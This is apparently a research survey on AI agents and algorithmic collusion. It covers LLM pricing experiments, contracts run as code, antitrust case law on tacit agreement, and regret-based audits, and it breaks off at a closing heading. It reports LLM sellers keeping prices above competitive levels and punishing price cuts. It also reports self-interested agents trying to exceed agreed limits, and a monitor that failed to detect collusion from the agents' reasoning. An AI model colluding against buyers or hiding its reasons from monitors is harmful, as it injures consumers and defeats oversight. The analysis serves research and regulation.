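Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report a version of these games in which the code was hidden, so we can't tell how much reading the code contributed. They also cite an earlier study by Hutter, in which agents that learned by trial and error didn't settle on cooperation even though they could see each other's strategies.

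### Strategies written in prose

If a language model will read the strategies anyway, the players could write them in ordinary English instead of code. In Glass's game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Before the dictator decides, a language model reads both players' strategies and works out what the dictator's strategy implies. The players then swap roles.

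Glass assumes that extra units are worth less to a player who already has many. Keeping everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, and an equal split is worth 3.43 to each player. Splitting equally therefore leaves the dictator 0.68 worse off and makes the other player better off by about five times that amount.

Nine strategies, about 500 words in all, played against each other and against copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions. Six of them did as follows:

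| Strategy | Rule | Shared with | Received from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | share with anyone who would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | share with cooperators, unless they share with everyone | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | share with strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
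| Generous | always share | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | never share | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Glass concludes that conditional cooperation wins. Straightforward reciprocity did rank first, but the runner-up shared with only three of the nine strategies, including itself, and finished 0.05 behind. Transparency therefore rewarded fairly exclusive sharing almost as well as reciprocity.

Two agents can read each other perfectly and still conflict over how to treat a third. The coalition and Chivalry also took everything from each other. Both punish selfish players, but the coalition takes from players who always share, and Chivalry punishes anyone who does that.

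When Mirror meets itself, its rule is circular, and it would be satisfied whether both copies share or both keep. FairBot resolves a similar circularity through Löb's theorem. Here the model simply chose sharing, and in a similar case it explained that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat are cooperative by nature. Other models mostly interpreted the strategies the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 matched 78.

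The tournament leaves out several things that would worry a regulator. Its rules banned secret handshakes, meaningless phrases by which members of a group might recognise each other. Nobody could lie either, because the published text was the strategy itself. The payoffs also favour sharing. Glass calculates that selfish strategies would take over if an equal split were worth less than half as much to each player as keeping everything.

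Glass mentions another benchmark, CoopEval, in which stronger reasoning models defected more readily in games played only once. Glass suggests that these models might cooperate if they could read each other's policies. This is a reasonable guess, but the models in this tournament only carried out other people's strategies.

### When nobody gains by cheating

Reading code can also help agents that have no conflict. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave o4-mini one agent's program and asked it to write the best response for the other agent. The model tested and revised the response, then did the same for the first agent. The researchers used code because one neural network can't make practical use of another's weights.

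In one of their games, both players get 11 if they both choose the first of three options, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. An agent might avoid the first option if it had to guess what its partner would choose. Because these agents could read each other's programs, they didn't have to guess, and the pairs reached the best result at once in this game and almost at once in two similar ones. They did less well when collecting food on a grid, where both had to arrive at the same item together. They sometimes came close to the best known score, but their average fluctuated and fell towards the end.

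Both players wanted the same outcome in all these games, so the games didn't test trust. But the results suggest that disclosed code could help the firms that share a network, once they have agreed to protect it.

### Contracts that run as code

Agents can also bind themselves through a shared program without reading each other's code. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents negotiate a contract before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, the contract was only a written promise. In another, a coding agent turned it into a program that enforced the terms. The players could also choose how much effort to put in, and no contract could observe that effort.

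The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in 30 scenarios each. The table shows the average scores, where 100 is the best joint outcome:

| | Told to maximise own payoff | No added instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Written promise | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Contract enforced by code | 39 | 87 | 100 |

Agents given no added instruction did as well with a bare promise as with an enforced contract. Enforcement mattered once the researchers told the agents to look after themselves, as a business deploying them probably would. Even then, it achieved only part of what was possible. Under enforced contracts, agents chose the cooperative action 82% of the time, but they often put in little effort because the program couldn't detect how much they made. When the researchers removed the hidden effort, most of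 the shortfall disappeared.

In a second experiment, agents shared a fishing pond and could write limits on the catch into code. Self-interested agents tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds when it was written into code, compared with 39% when the agreement was only a promise. The code blocked these attempts, but the agents often set the limit too low and seldom corrected it.

Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts need agents that care about others' welfare. Their evidence is weaker than the scores of 100 make it look, because they produced such agents with a line in the prompt that a rival can't see. A single selfish agent can also take advantage of the rest. The researchers suggest that agents might check each other's source code for concern about others' welfare, but this would bring back the difficulties of predicting what a disclosed program will do.

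### Sellers that see only prices

Early laboratory work on automated pricing used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which prices are profitable. These programs could learn to keep prices high, but training them took so long and cost so much that the danger seemed remote. A language model can start setting prices immediately, without this training.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two models set prices for competing products. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. It could not send messages and didn't know that its rival was a machine. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level.

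Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One set repeated that long-term profit was the goal, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high with both, but with the first, profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could earn.

The agents' written reasoning often mentioned the risk of a price war. To test whether this affected their decisions, the researchers rewound a session and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to answer a low price with several periods of low prices, much as a cartel punishes a member that cheats.

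Later experiments have mostly confirmed the main finding. Fish and colleagues report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 in a 2026 version of their paper. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell, and they divided the market between themselves.

It is less clear whether telling agents not to collude helps. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Each session lasted 300 periods and began near the competitive price. The last column shows the share of a cartel's potential extra profit that the sellers earned.

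| Instruction | Average price | Share of the cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| (Competitive benchmark) | 1.47 | 0% |
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 44% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 1% |
| (Cartel benchmark) | 1.93 | 100% |

The instruction to avoid collusion reduced profits and raised prices, which left both buyers and sellers worse off. This seems to be a weakness of the small model, because similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found a much better result. Patient agents running copies of DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% above the competitive price, but patient agents simply told to avoid collusion charged 29% below it. A capable model can probably follow such an instruction, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give it.

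Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal that it is colluding. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity, which changed prices and moved the sellers' share of the cartel's extra profit from about 1% to 78%. A second model read the sellers' reasoning and put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Fish and colleagues had seen prices move when they changed the reasoning itself. Together, these results suggest that written reasoning can influence an agent without being a reliable record of why it acts.

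### Handing over the price, or asking for advice

A seller makes a commitment when it gives an algorithm control of its prices, but not when it only asks for advice. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an experiment with 300 people.

Each person ran one of two firms selling the same product to 60 simulated customers, who would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another. One group set prices by hand. People in the second group could let an algorithm set their prices at the start of each game, but then couldn't take back control until the game ended. The third group could ask for the algorithm's advice and ignore it in any round.

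The algorithm had learned a collusive rule by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4 as long as its rival does. If the rival undercuts it, the algorithm charges 1 until both firms have done so, and then returns to 4. The rival therefore earns less by undercutting. Two firms that charge 4 earn 120 each per round. A firm that drops to 3 earns 180 in that round but only 30 in the next, when both charge 1, so it makes 210 over two rounds instead of 240.

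People undercut the algorithm anyway. Between 45% and 86% of them adopted it, depending on the group and the game. More people adopted it when they could override it, and adoption fell in both groups offered the algorithm as people gained experience. In the first of the five games, prices were highest in the group that could hand over control completely. By the last game, the group with no algorithm charged significantly more than either of the other groups.

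The result casts some doubt on the theory that algorithms make high prices almost inevitable. An algorithm that colludes reliably with its own copy lost much of its effect when people could choose whether to use it. The ability to commit didn't solve this, because a firm that had delegated to the algorithm was bound while its rival might not be. A deposit from only one player fails for the same reason.

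The experiment by Normann and colleagues does not show that keeping people involved protects buyers. It tested one fixed algorithm in a market with six possible prices, over five games. A pricing manager with months of experience might learn to leave the algorithm alone. If both firms replaced their managers with AI agents, there might be no one left who would undercut.

### Would real markets behave like this?

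Sceptics reply that these markets are too simple. Most have two sellers, steady demand, constant costs and no new competitors, and the agents meet hundreds of times. Real sellers face changing demand and new rivals. High prices in the laboratory may therefore reflect the design of the game more than any tendency in the agents.

The *Collusion Risks* paper answers that real markets also have features that make coordination easier, such as predictable seasons and the same competitors year after year. This is fair, but it shows only that the bias could go either way. The paper goes too far when it argues that nobody can measure collusive profits in a real market because nobody knows the true demand. Researchers studying German petrol stations compared margins at stations with and without competitors, which didn't require knowing the exact demand.

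Another reason for doubt about the older algorithms is that their high prices may be partly a mistake that better software would correct. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss research suggesting that learning algorithms keep prices high because they stop experimenting too soon, and that forcing them to try more prices brings prices down. This explanation fits language models less well, because they don't learn prices through long trial and error, and the much more capable GPT-5.2 still charged too much.

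There is little field evidence on language models. The petrol stations adopted their software around 2017, before anyone used a language model to set prices. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have been growing more profitable anyway. Fish and colleagues also name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing, so better data may become available.

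A marketplace could run a convincing test by giving each seller access to a pricing agent on a random date and recording the sellers' prices and costs. The sceptics would have a good case if margins didn't rise where two rivals both had agents, but it would count against them if margins rose only there, as they did at the petrol stations.

To test the effect of reading code, researchers would also need to compare sellers whose agents can see each other's programs with sellers whose agents see only prices. None of these experiments has made that comparison, even in a laboratory. A marketplace that wanted to try it would first need legal advice on whether sellers may read each other's pricing code.

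## Is reading a rival's code an agreement? Antitrust law on tacit collusion

Legal advice on this question would have to rest on analogy, because the closest precedents concern a letter to film distributors, airline fare codes and a message on a Lithuanian travel-booking system. On those precedents, a seller that merely reads a rival's published code has probably not made an agreement under American law. The legal risk is much greater if each program checks for the other's promise before raising a price, and sellers who lock up deposits to keep prices high have almost certainly formed a cartel. Contact between competitors also matters under European law, which may therefore cover cases that American law does not.

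### What section 1 requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a café that promises to buy all its bread from one baker shuts out other bakers. The Supreme Court therefore limited the law to unreasonable restraints. An enforcer has to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

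The second part is easy when competitors have agreed on prices. Courts treat this as illegal per se, which means that they don't examine its effects or consider justifications. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, cites a count in which 97% of rule-of-reason cases failed at the first step, where the plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition.

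An agreement to fix prices is illegal even if software carries it out. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in 2015 to agreeing with other sellers to fix prices using software. Cases are harder when nobody has agreed to anything. In *White v. R.M. Packer* (2011), customers sued four of the nine petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, where prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. Each station could see the others' signs and match a price cut before many drivers noticed it, so none had much reason to cut first. The customers lost because they had no evidence of an agreement. The court also agreed with the stations that they did not have to stop posting their prices.

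### How courts infer an agreement

Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of a conspiracy, so courts let them prove an agreement from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a company that controlled the first-run cinemas in several Texas cities wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make second-run cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket. A distributor that did this alone risked losing business, but all of them stood to gain if they did it together. The letter named every recipient, so each knew that the others had received the same proposal. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court held that it was enough for a conspiracy that each knew about the joint plan and took part.

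*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) also involved film distributors, who all refused to give new films to a cinema in suburban Baltimore. This time the distributors won, because each could make more money from a busy downtown cinema whatever the others did. The Supreme Court said that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement.

Under *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a plaintiff also needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action and points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Monsanto stopped supplying weedkiller to a discount distributor after other distributors complained about the discounter's prices. The Court said that complaints followed by a termination were not enough, since a manufacturer may listen to complaints and then decide for itself. Monsanto still lost because it had pressed other discounters to charge its suggested prices, and one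 had said it would.

Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to meet part of this test at the start of a lawsuit. Customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons, and the complaint contained too little to suggest an agreement. A plaintiff usually gets access to the code of a defendant's pricing agent only after the complaint has survived, so customers may need to make a plausible case before they can see the best evidence for it.

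Lawyers call the extra evidence "plus factors". Common examples are a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, and signs of an ordinary conspiracy, such as meetings or exchanges of confidential data.

### Turner and Posner

Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that courts should leave tacit collusion alone. A firm with few rivals, he reasoned, has to consider how they will respond, just as it has to consider its costs. In a market with a hundred equal sellers, one that doubles its sales takes about 1% of each rival's business, and the rivals may not notice. With three sellers, it takes half of each rival's business, and they are bound to respond. Turner also saw no sensible order a judge could give. Telling a firm to ignore its rivals' reactions would require it to price irrationally,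 and telling it what to charge would make the court a price regulator.

Richard Posner disagreed in 1969, comparing tacit collusion to a newspaper advertisement offering $10 for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without having to say anything. Similarly, a seller makes an offer by raising its price, and a rival accepts by raising its own. Posner thought the usual penalties could deter firms, since they choose to go along with high prices.

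Turner and Posner both accepted that people can agree by their actions. Turner objected to the remedy, and the courts have mostly followed him. Posner eventually did too. As a judge in 2015, he wrote the decision in *Text Messaging*, which rejected a claim against four mobile phone companies because the evidence showed no more than tacit collusion.

Published code fits Posner's comparison better than a posted price does. A high price on a petrol station's sign could mean many things, but a program that will charge 4 for as long as its rival charges 4 sets out the terms of the offer. Published code also avoids some of Turner's objection, because a court could order the firm to stop publishing the program without telling the firm what to charge.

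### Announcements, fare codes and invitations

Courts have sometimes treated parallel pricing as an agreement because the firms communicated in a way they could have avoided. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), a Washington estate agent told competitors at a private dinner that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7% and didn't care what they did. Several later did the same, and an appeals court upheld their convictions. Sethi points out that no customers were at the dinner to benefit from the announcement.

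The *Airline Tariff Publishing* case involved a computer system through which airlines told travel agents about fares. Airlines also used it to post future increases, with codes that linked one route to another. An airline could propose a higher fare, see whether others matched it, and postpone the increase if they didn't. The airlines argued that advance notice helped travellers, but the Justice Department replied that nobody could buy a ticket at the proposed fares. In a settlement completed in 1994, the airlines agreed to stop using the codes as signals and to stop announcing most increases in advance, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

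This is probably the closest precedent for pricing agents that read each other's code. Anyone could in theory look at the fares, but only competitors had much use for the hidden messages. Likewise, most shoppers would have little use for 5,000 lines of pricing code.

The *Ethyl* case (1984) points the other way. Four makers of lead additives for petrol gave customers advance notice of price increases, promised that no other customer would pay less, and charged the same delivered price everywhere. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought these facilitating practices kept prices high. It relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't always require an agreement. An appeals court overturned the FTC's decision. It said that the FTC must show an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason when firms have acted separately.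 Ethyl, one of the four makers, had adopted some of these practices when it had no competitors to collude with, and customers liked them.

The FTC is now testing this rule against Amazon. It alleges that an algorithm called Project Nessie predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price if they seemed likely to, and lowered it again if they didn't follow. The FTC says this earned Amazon over $1 billion. According to Sethi, the court allowed the claim to proceed in 2024, but treated the algorithm as one firm's own conduct, which section 5 covers only if the firm had an anticompetitive purpose. An agent that could read its rivals' code could predict their reactions with less uncertainty than Nessie, which had only past prices to go on.

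The FTC also uses section 5 against invitations to collude. Section 1 doesn't cover an offer that the other side turns down, because there is no agreement. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, one of two publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a public call that Valassis would stop chasing its competitor's customers, but return to the price war if the competitor kept chasing Valassis's. A pricing program that rewards high prices and punishes cuts contains much the same offer. Valassis settled, as companies usually do in these cases, so courts have had little chance to decide the limits of this power.

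### One adviser for competing hotels

Most of the recent lawsuits involve competitors that take advice from the same software company. The plaintiffs argue that the company is the hub of a wheel and its clients are the spokes. A court still needs evidence of a rim, which is an agreement among the clients.

RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the best-known example. The Justice Department alleged that its clients charged within 5% of the recommended rent over 85% of the time, and quoted an executive who wanted landlords to "move in unison versus against each other". A federal judge in Tennessee let tenants' claims proceed in 2023, but under the rule of reason. In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, though the software could still learn from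 such data once it was at least a year old.

In 2024 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss a claim against Yardi, which sells similar software, and said the alleged scheme would be illegal per se. The following year, a California judge ruled for the company in a separate case, after evidence that included its source code showed that Yardi didn't use one landlord's confidential data to advise another.

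The two appeal decisions so far both involve casino hotels and one product, Cendyn's Rainmaker. Guests in Las Vegas lost *Gibson v. Cendyn* in the Ninth Circuit in August 2025. They had first claimed both that the hotels conspired with each other and that each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn restrained trade, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). They dropped the conspiracy claim on appeal, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026). The court rejected the licence claim because the hotels remained free to ignore Rainmaker's price recommendations. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's page on *Gibson v. Cendyn*.

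Sethi describes *Gibson* as a ruling that competitors who use the same pricing service engage only in lawful parallel conduct. This makes the decision sound broader than it was, because the guests who sued were no longer arguing that the hotels had agreed with each other.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit did consider that argument in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, and revived a claim by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its confidential prices and occupancy, knowing that its competitors did the same, and that Rainmaker used the combined data to recommend prices to them all. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, that staff needed special permission to override one, and that Cendyn scored the hotels on how often they did.

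The hotels' prices also looked odd, because occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22%. A casino hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, because its guests also gamble. The judges thought a hotel would keep its price high while rooms stood empty only if it expected the others to do the same, and added that "we can think of no other explanation". This seems too confident. The guests also relied on a 25% increase in room prices between 2019 and 2022, but general inflation accounts for more than half of that, and hotels sometimes raise prices because they have improved the rooms.

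The hotels argued that a conspiracy was unlikely because they had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years. The Third Circuit replied that what mattered was how they later used it together. The court also rejected the lower court's demand that the guests explain how the algorithm exchanged data, since they could not inspect Cendyn's software so early in the case. Rejecting that demand would help plaintiffs who suspect that two agents are reading each other's code.

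One group supporting the hotels asked whether petrol stations that use the same pricing formulas in a spreadsheet would also be conspirators. The judges answered that the guests had alleged much more than identical formulas. The guests alleged that the hotels pooled confidential data and that each hotel could be confident the others wouldn't undercut it. The decision lets the claim proceed, but the guests still have to prove it.

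Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeal courts are in conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict for the Supreme Court to resolve. Paul, Weiss note an important difference in the facts as well as the legal theory, since the Las Vegas guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. Holland & Knight (2026) see courts converging on a test under which claims tend to survive if competitors pooled confidential data and fail otherwise. That test doesn't work well for published code, because two sellers that publish their programs have pooled nothing confidential but may know more about each other's future prices than the hotels did.

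### California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies whether or not the data a pricing algorithm uses are confidential. The California State Assembly's *AB 325 Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. A tool that a firm develops only for itself is outside this definition.

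Under the California bill, using or distributing a common pricing algorithm is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which state law already prohibited, or if the person doing so coerces another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The coercion rule is new, but the bill doesn't define coercion. A software company that threatens to cut off a hotel for ignoring its advice would probably be coercing the hotel. It is less clear whether a large seller coerces a small one by publishing a program that will start a price war if the small one charges less.

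The law also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust statute. A complaint must contain facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but not facts tending to rule out independent action. This may not be the clear break from *Twombly* that the Assembly's analysis describes, because the Third Circuit applied *Twombly* in the Atlantic City case without requiring the guests to rule out every innocent explanation.

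Opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that price-fixing by computer was already illegal, and that a vague law would discourage shops from using software that also helps them cut prices. Some of their criticism was aimed at a ban on using "nonpublic competitor data" that seems to come from an earlier draft. Their complaint about vagueness still applies to the word "coerces".

New York's rent law, in force since December 2025, covers a narrower market but requires less proof. It applies to software that collects rents, lease terms or occupancy figures from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends what to charge. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the data were public. It fits RealPage's business well, but is a poorer fit for two landlords whose own agents read each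 other's code, because they have no common adviser.

### Contact between competitors in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers that had protected each other's national markets, the Court of Justice explained that a concerted practice doesn't require an actual plan. Each firm must decide independently how to act on the market. It may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that is meant to influence their conduct or that reveals how it intends to behave.

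Reading a program could count as adapting intelligently or as indirect contact. Two later cases help to decide between them.

In *Wood Pulp* (1993), producers announced their prices to customers a few months ahead, and the prices were often the same. The Court largely annulled the Commission's findings. Similar prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation, and paper makers had wanted the announcements because pulp was a large part of their costs. The Court also reasoned that the announcements didn't reduce each producer's uncertainty about what the others would do next. Published code does reduce that uncertainty, particularly if the seller has also bound itself not to change it. A seller that relied on *Wood Pulp* would therefore need to show that its customers had a real use for the code.

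*Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message saying it would limit discounts to 3%, then changed the software to do so. The agencies could still give bigger discounts, but only by taking extra steps. The Court said that a national court may presume that an agency took part if it knew about the message and didn't object. The agency could rebut this by publicly distancing itself, reporting the matter to the authorities or regularly giving bigger discounts. However, proof that the administrator sent the message did not by itself show that an agency had read it.

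A similar dispute about AI agents might be easier to settle, because an agent's logs can record what it read and when. But the logs don't establish whether the deployer knew, since a firm whose agent reads thousands of files a day may never learn that one of them contained a rival's pricing rule.

### Four ways to use code

Suppose that A and B are the only two sellers of a product, and each uses an AI agent to set its price.

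In the first case, A publishes its agent's code, which charges the high price as long as B does and matches any cut within a minute. B's agent reads the code and raises its price. Under section 1, B's conduct looks most like that of the petrol stations, because B has only responded sensibly to public information. A is at greater risk. If it published the code so that customers could rely on a price-matching promise, it has a legitimate reason like those that saved the practices in *Ethyl*. If it used a format that only rivals' agents look for, the case is closer to the airlines' fare codes, and the FTC could treat the code as an invitation to collude even if B ignored it. In Europe, B is at risk as well, because it has learned how a competitor intends to behave and acted on it.

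In the second case, each program charges the high price only if it finds a matching clause in the other. This is much harder to defend, because the clause has no effect unless the competitor has one too, and customers gain nothing from it. When both programs find a match, each seller has received the kind of promise that conspirators exchange at a meeting. A court could reasonably apply *Interstate Circuit*, in which each distributor knew of a joint plan and took part.

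The sellers' best defense is that neither needed the other's consent. In the models of pricing algorithms, a seller facing low prices may lose nothing by offering to match, so each might have added the clause alone, hoping the other would too. That would explain why each seller added the clause, but not why both programs then keep the price high after each confirms what the other will do. A court that objected only to matching text would also miss programs like FairBot, which don't compare texts.

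If the agents added the clauses without being told to, the deployers could argue that they never consciously committed to anything. Treating the agent as a tool attributes its prices to the deployer, but doesn't establish the deployer's state of mind. This defence would weaken quickly once an engineer noticed the clauses and the company left them in place.

In the third case, A and B run identical programs. Identical code is weak evidence of an agreement if both bought a popular product that sets each firm's price separately, as in the spreadsheet example, which the Third Circuit distinguished from what the hotels allegedly did. Identical code is stronger evidence if the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Separate programmers would almost never write identical text, so the sellers must have communicated or used a common source. If a trade association had emailed them the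 text as a way to avoid price wars, the email would resemble the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. In California, the program could be a common pricing algorithm because both firms use it, but a plaintiff would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion.

In the fourth case, A and B each lock 1.5 in one smart contract and lose it if they charge less than the high price. This is price-fixing because both sellers have accepted the same terms, and American courts would treat it as illegal per se. It doesn't matter that no court would enforce the contract, that the deployers never met, or that one of them later cheated. Using two contracts, each of which applies only if the other exists, would hardly help, because the sellers would still have accepted a common scheme.

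If the firms used the same smart contract to make each other install a security measure on a shared network, they would still have an agreement, but not one about prices. A court would normally apply the rule of reason and could consider the benefits to users. Antitrust law can therefore distinguish between the two uses of a deposit described at the start, provided somebody can see what the deposit is for.

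### Should the rule change for algorithms?

Sethi thinks the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion no longer hold where algorithms are involved. In Sethi's view, courts tolerate it because they can't reliably tell it from innocent parallel pricing and have no good way to stop it. Algorithms make both problems easier to solve. An expert can read a simple program's rules, and can use a simulated market to test a program that has learned its own strategy. When software advises many competitors, an economist can check whether their prices rise as more of them adopt it. A court can then order a firm to remove the feature that rewards high prices and punishes low ones, while leaving the firm free to use pricing software and choose its own prices.

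Sethi would therefore treat such features as a "tacit agreement", a category that courts already recognise in principle. This approach would cover sellers whose algorithms use only public data, and sellers whose agents learned to collude without being told to. Sethi prefers it to relying on the FTC Act, which private plaintiffs can't use. Private plaintiffs started most of the cases about pricing algorithms.

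Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the doctrine. Courts demand strong proof partly because they assume that cartels tend to collapse. Fisher argues that cartels often last, and that algorithms make them more stable, so wrongly dismissing a case now does more harm. Fisher is a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, which supported the guests in the Atlantic City case. Fisher proposes that courts ban the shared use of pricing tools that keep prices above the competitive level. A court could fairly easily order such a ban, but it wouldn't cover two sellers that each use their own program.

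Sethi's broader rule would reach them, and it raises Turner's question again, as one of Sethi's own examples shows. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs that priced a biology textbook based on each other's price. One charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.99830 times the first's. Each full cycle raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost over $23 million. Both pricing formulas depended on the competitor's price, but no sensible seller would have wanted the result.

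A rule that always undercuts the competitor by 1% also depends on the competitor's price, but it is ordinary competition. Matching is harder to classify. Sethi counts Amazon's alleged practice of matching discounts as collusive because it gave other shops less reason to offer them. Yet matching also gives Amazon's customers a lower price today. A court that banned matching would protect the competitor that discounts first, but would also stop the other seller from offering the same discount. Firms can face criminal charges and triple damages under section 1, so they need to know in advance which of these pricing rules they may use.

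Defenders of the present law would add that it already covers the worst cases. Schrepel, for example, trusts lawyers to fit algorithmic collusion into existing categories. The Atlantic City decision gives this view some support, because the Third Circuit revived the claim using plus factors that courts have applied for decades.

The argument for changing the law is stronger for code that sellers show each other than for algorithms in general. A court could prohibit sellers from giving competitors access to their pricing code and still allow public prices and price matching. Customers would lose little, because they can compare prices without reading the code that set them. The rule could exempt code that handles security or a particular trade between two firms. It wouldn't stop agents from keeping prices high if they can work out each other's strategies from prices alone, and the experiments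 with language models suggest that some can keep prices high without seeing any code.

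## Can auditors tell harmful agreements from useful ones?

A ban on showing pricing code to competitors would miss agents that keep prices high without seeing each other's code. An auditor could instead examine the prices an agent has charged, its answers to questions, its behavior while trading, or its results in tests required before deployment.

All of these approaches face the same difficulty. Two firms that share the cost of a security measure can have exactly the same payoffs as two sellers that keep a price high.

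### Could the seller have earned more?

A competitive seller charges whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. A cartel member charges more than that and passes up the profit from undercutting. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes measuring how much profit a seller passes up.

The auditor takes each price the seller used and works out which other price would have earned the most in the same rounds, leaving the rivals' prices and the customers unchanged. The average gain per round is the seller's calibrated regret:

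R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round. The rule σ replaces one price with another, for example "charge 0.50 whenever you charged 0.60". A seller counts as competitive if R shrinks towards zero as T grows.

In one of their examples, each customer values two products at random amounts between 0 and 1 and buys whichever is the better deal, if either is worth its price. Seller 1's product costs 0.1 to make and seller 2's costs 0.2. If prices move in steps of 0.05, competition leads to prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose that the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead. Seller 1's options are then:

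| Seller 1's price | Chance of a sale | Profit if its cost is 0.1 | Profit if its cost is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 43.9% | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 38.9% | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 33.9% | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 28.9% | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

Seller 1 earns 0.1694 per round and could have earned 0.1755 by charging 0.50, so its regret is about 0.006.

Seller 1 could object that its rival would have matched the price cut, so the cut would not have raised its profit. The audit deliberately leaves out the rival's response, because fear of that response is what keeps the price high. This also means a seller can always pass the audit through its own actions, whatever its rivals do.

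The auditor looks for a separate replacement for each price because a seller may know things that others don't. A hotel can charge more on weekdays and still pass, as long as it couldn't have done better with a different weekday price. Looking only for the best single price would miss some collusion. Suppose seller 1 can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, but keeping the 0.30 price and replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have.

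### What the audit needs, and how a seller could pass wrongly

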